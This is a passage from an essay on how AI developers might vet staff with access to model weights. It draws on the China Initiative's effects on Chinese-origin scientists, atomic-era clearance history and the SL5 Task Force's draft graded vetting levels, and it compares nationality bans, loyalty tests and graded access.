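A private employer has weaker tools than the US government. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how a federal clearance works today. An agency sponsors the applicant, who fills in a detailed questionnaire. An investigator checks records and may interview people, and a trained official decides whether to grant the clearance. Those who pass undergo continuous vetting, and those who fail may be able to appeal.

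An AI company can ask many of the same questions, but it cannot search intelligence files. It also does not have to offer a public appeal, so a rejected applicant is in much the same position as employees of British defence contractors before 1956, who had no right of appeal. The company may never discover that it rejected an honest person, because it has no further contact with them.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can protect a developer against the most capable states. Screening probably lowers the risk somewhat and is most worth doing for the few people who could copy the model weights.

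### What the China Initiative did to scientists

Historians cannot say how many physicists the atomic program's security checks deterred. The best modern evidence on the loss of talent comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. It mostly pursued scientists of Chinese origin over research integrity, especially failures to disclose ties with Chinese institutions on grant applications. The authorities arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* records that the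 Justice Department announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022.

Xie and colleagues used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later moved to an institution abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the published study, reports 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, including a 75 per cent increase after the Initiative began. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent.

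These figures do not show how many people left because of the Initiative. Departures were rising before it began, partly because China was investing heavily in science and offering returning scientists money and prestige. In the 2022 draft of the study, the number of junior scholars returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–10 level by 2018. By 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields, so most of the increase came before the Initiative. The later figures also cover the pandemic. Only a very small share of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States went to China.

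The researchers also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

The survey was not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that its likely biases would exaggerate the Initiative's effect. It is also much easier to think about leaving than to leave. Hostility outside work explains some of the answers, since 83 per cent of respondents had been insulted outside a professional setting in the past year. But fear of doing research still predicted thoughts of leaving after the researchers allowed for such insults, and two similar surveys gave similar results.

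There is some evidence that research suffered as well. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. It found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences after the investigations, and that the overall impact of their publications also fell. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said their research had suffered, but that is too few people to show how common this was.

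The China Initiative was a campaign of criminal investigations, mainly of university scientists who depended on federal grants. Ordinary vetting by an employer should frighten researchers less, and AI companies can pay them more to stay. But AI developers rely far more than Harwell did on foreign researchers, who can easily find work in other countries.

Of the 445 respondents in the survey who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal trouble if they made mistakes on forms. A developer that uses a long security questionnaire could reduce a similar fear by letting people correct honest mistakes without penalty.

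The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for a limited check with clear rules, but doubtful for measures that researchers believe target them because of their origin.

### The case for strict measures

The best argument for strict measures is that waiting is dangerous. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance in months. Britain arrested Fuchs five months after the first Soviet atomic test, too late to protect what he had already given away. A government that waits for proof of a major theft from an AI developer may also act too late, because nobody can force a thief to return every copy of the weights.

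Companies also have reasons to spend too little on security. Nevo points out that a company would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and may fall behind if it spends heavily while its competitors do not. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that the federal government must take responsibility for the developers' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

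Supporters could add that the American atomic programme survived strict screening. The Q clearance kept out very few people, and the United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb.

This is a strong case for government help and for thorough checks on people with access to the most dangerous models, but it does not show that nationality is the right test. Supporters of a ban on foreign staff can correctly reply that American investigators cannot easily check someone's past in China, and that a simple rule is quick to apply. But both points also applied to Fuchs and Davison, and a rule that excluded Fuchs would have excluded Davison too.

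### Vetting graded by access

Graded vetting matches the depth of a check to the damage a person could do with their access. Under a proposal published in Just Security, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a government investigation, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

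The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, has drafted a more elaborate version. SL5 means security level 5, the top of the RAND scale, and the group wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels.

| Level | Main requirements added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal-record checks |
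| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval for critical actions |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

Level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, but only in pairs. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, compared with every five years under British positive vetting.

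Graded vetting resembles the Q clearance and Britain's 1950 plan for positive vetting. The British scheme began with a few hundred posts but spread to many that did not need it. If AI developers expand vetting in the same way, their highest vetting levels will gradually fill with people whose jobs do not require them. The SL5 draft calls for an annual review of each job's level, which would help only if reviewers were willing to lower some levels.

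The draft also requires staff at every level to complete a long questionnaire modelled on the government's clearance form. Its coverage is closer to that of Truman's programme for all federal employees than to that of positive vetting, though its purpose is different. Just Security's lighter check for most staff is better, because the company would spend less time on people with little access and collect less private information about them.

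Like positive vetting, graded vetting depends on the need-to-know rule. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin.

### Government clearances for key staff

Nevo wants US security agencies to design the screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry, mainly so that officials can share secret intelligence about threats with them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes wider access to government vetting among several forms of voluntary cooperation. The SL5 Task Force is developing a government route as well as its private one. Its *Personnel Screening* rates the government route as the stronger but warns that it may need new legislation.

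The closest precedent is again the Q clearance. It had advantages that a private scheme lacks, including access to government files and, eventually, published criteria and a right to a hearing. But it was slow at first, and a two-month delay would matter more at an AI developer, where the project might change before the person could start.

Oppenheimer's case suggests that the more serious danger is officials using security clearances to punish people for their policy views. His opponents used a security hearing to discredit him in a dispute over nuclear policy. AI researchers also argue publicly about how governments and companies should use their work, and if they needed clearances, officials could do the same to them. Independent appeals would reduce this danger but not remove it.

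A clearance requirement would also exclude many of the people developers want to keep, because the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens. The government would need a separate procedure for foreign staff, and Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens as an unsolved problem.

### Barring foreign staff from the strongest models

Some Trump administration officials reportedly proposed barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and the licence order of June 2026 briefly had that effect at Anthropic. Such a ban resembles the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and Harwell's reported rule against foreign-born recruits.

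The Act may have kept some secrets from Soviet spies in Britain, but neither rule could stop home-grown spies such as Greenglass and Nunn May. The Act also denied Britain help with its bomb, but Britain still built one.

A ban on foreign nationals at an AI developer would probably have similar results. It would stop some foreign spies, but it would miss citizens who sold secrets and remove many honest people. It could also send talented staff to a rival, as happened with Qian Xuesen. In June 2026 a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift its order, arguing that keeping foreign nationals from Anthropic's models could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

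### A researcher whose parents live in a rival state

A leading researcher at an American AI developer might be someone who grew up in China, works in the United States on a visa, calls her parents in Shanghai every week and visits them once a year. Even if nobody has found anything against her, Chinese officials could threaten her parents to make her hand over secrets.

A nationality bar would take away her access immediately. This would protect any model she had not yet worked on, but not the training methods she already knew, and she might leave for a job in China. If the bar followed the deemed-export rules, she would regain access on becoming a permanent resident, though her parents would be as exposed to threats as before. A colleague with American citizenship whose parents lived on the same street as hers would never have lost access.

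A loyalty test would assess a foreign employee's allegiance to the United States, which makes little sense when she is a citizen of another country. It would also miss the danger, which is that someone could coerce her. Under the "reasonable doubt" standard of 1951, a board could treat her parents as grounds for doubt and dismiss her even from a job with no access to secrets.

In a positive inquiry, investigators would ask about her parents, travel, debts and business interests, and whether anyone had approached her or her family. These questions are useful because hiding an approach would be a serious warning sign. But investigators could not easily check her answers in China, and no answer could remove the possibility of a threat, as MI5 found with Davison.

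The inquiry could also become a nationality bar in practice. Under the "substantive contacts" test that Just Security recommends as a model, her visits and weekly calls would both count as signs of risk. Investigators would need to distinguish ordinary family contact from dealings with officials, or they would flag almost everyone with close relatives in China.

Graded access would begin with what her job requires, which is probably running experiments on the model but not copying its weights. The company could let her work on its own systems, record what she does, limit how much data can leave, and require a second person to approve any transfer of weights. Someone who threatened her parents could then get much less from her. She could still reveal methods from memory, so the company would accept some risk in return for her work.

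This is the best of the four approaches because it does not depend on predicting how she would behave under threat. It would work better if she could report a threat without automatically losing her job. Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI staff to contact the government when they are threatened. The company might still reasonably refuse her a post with direct control of the weights, which could limit her career. In that case, the company should tell her why, as Harwell failed to do with Peierls, and let someone outside her team review the decision.
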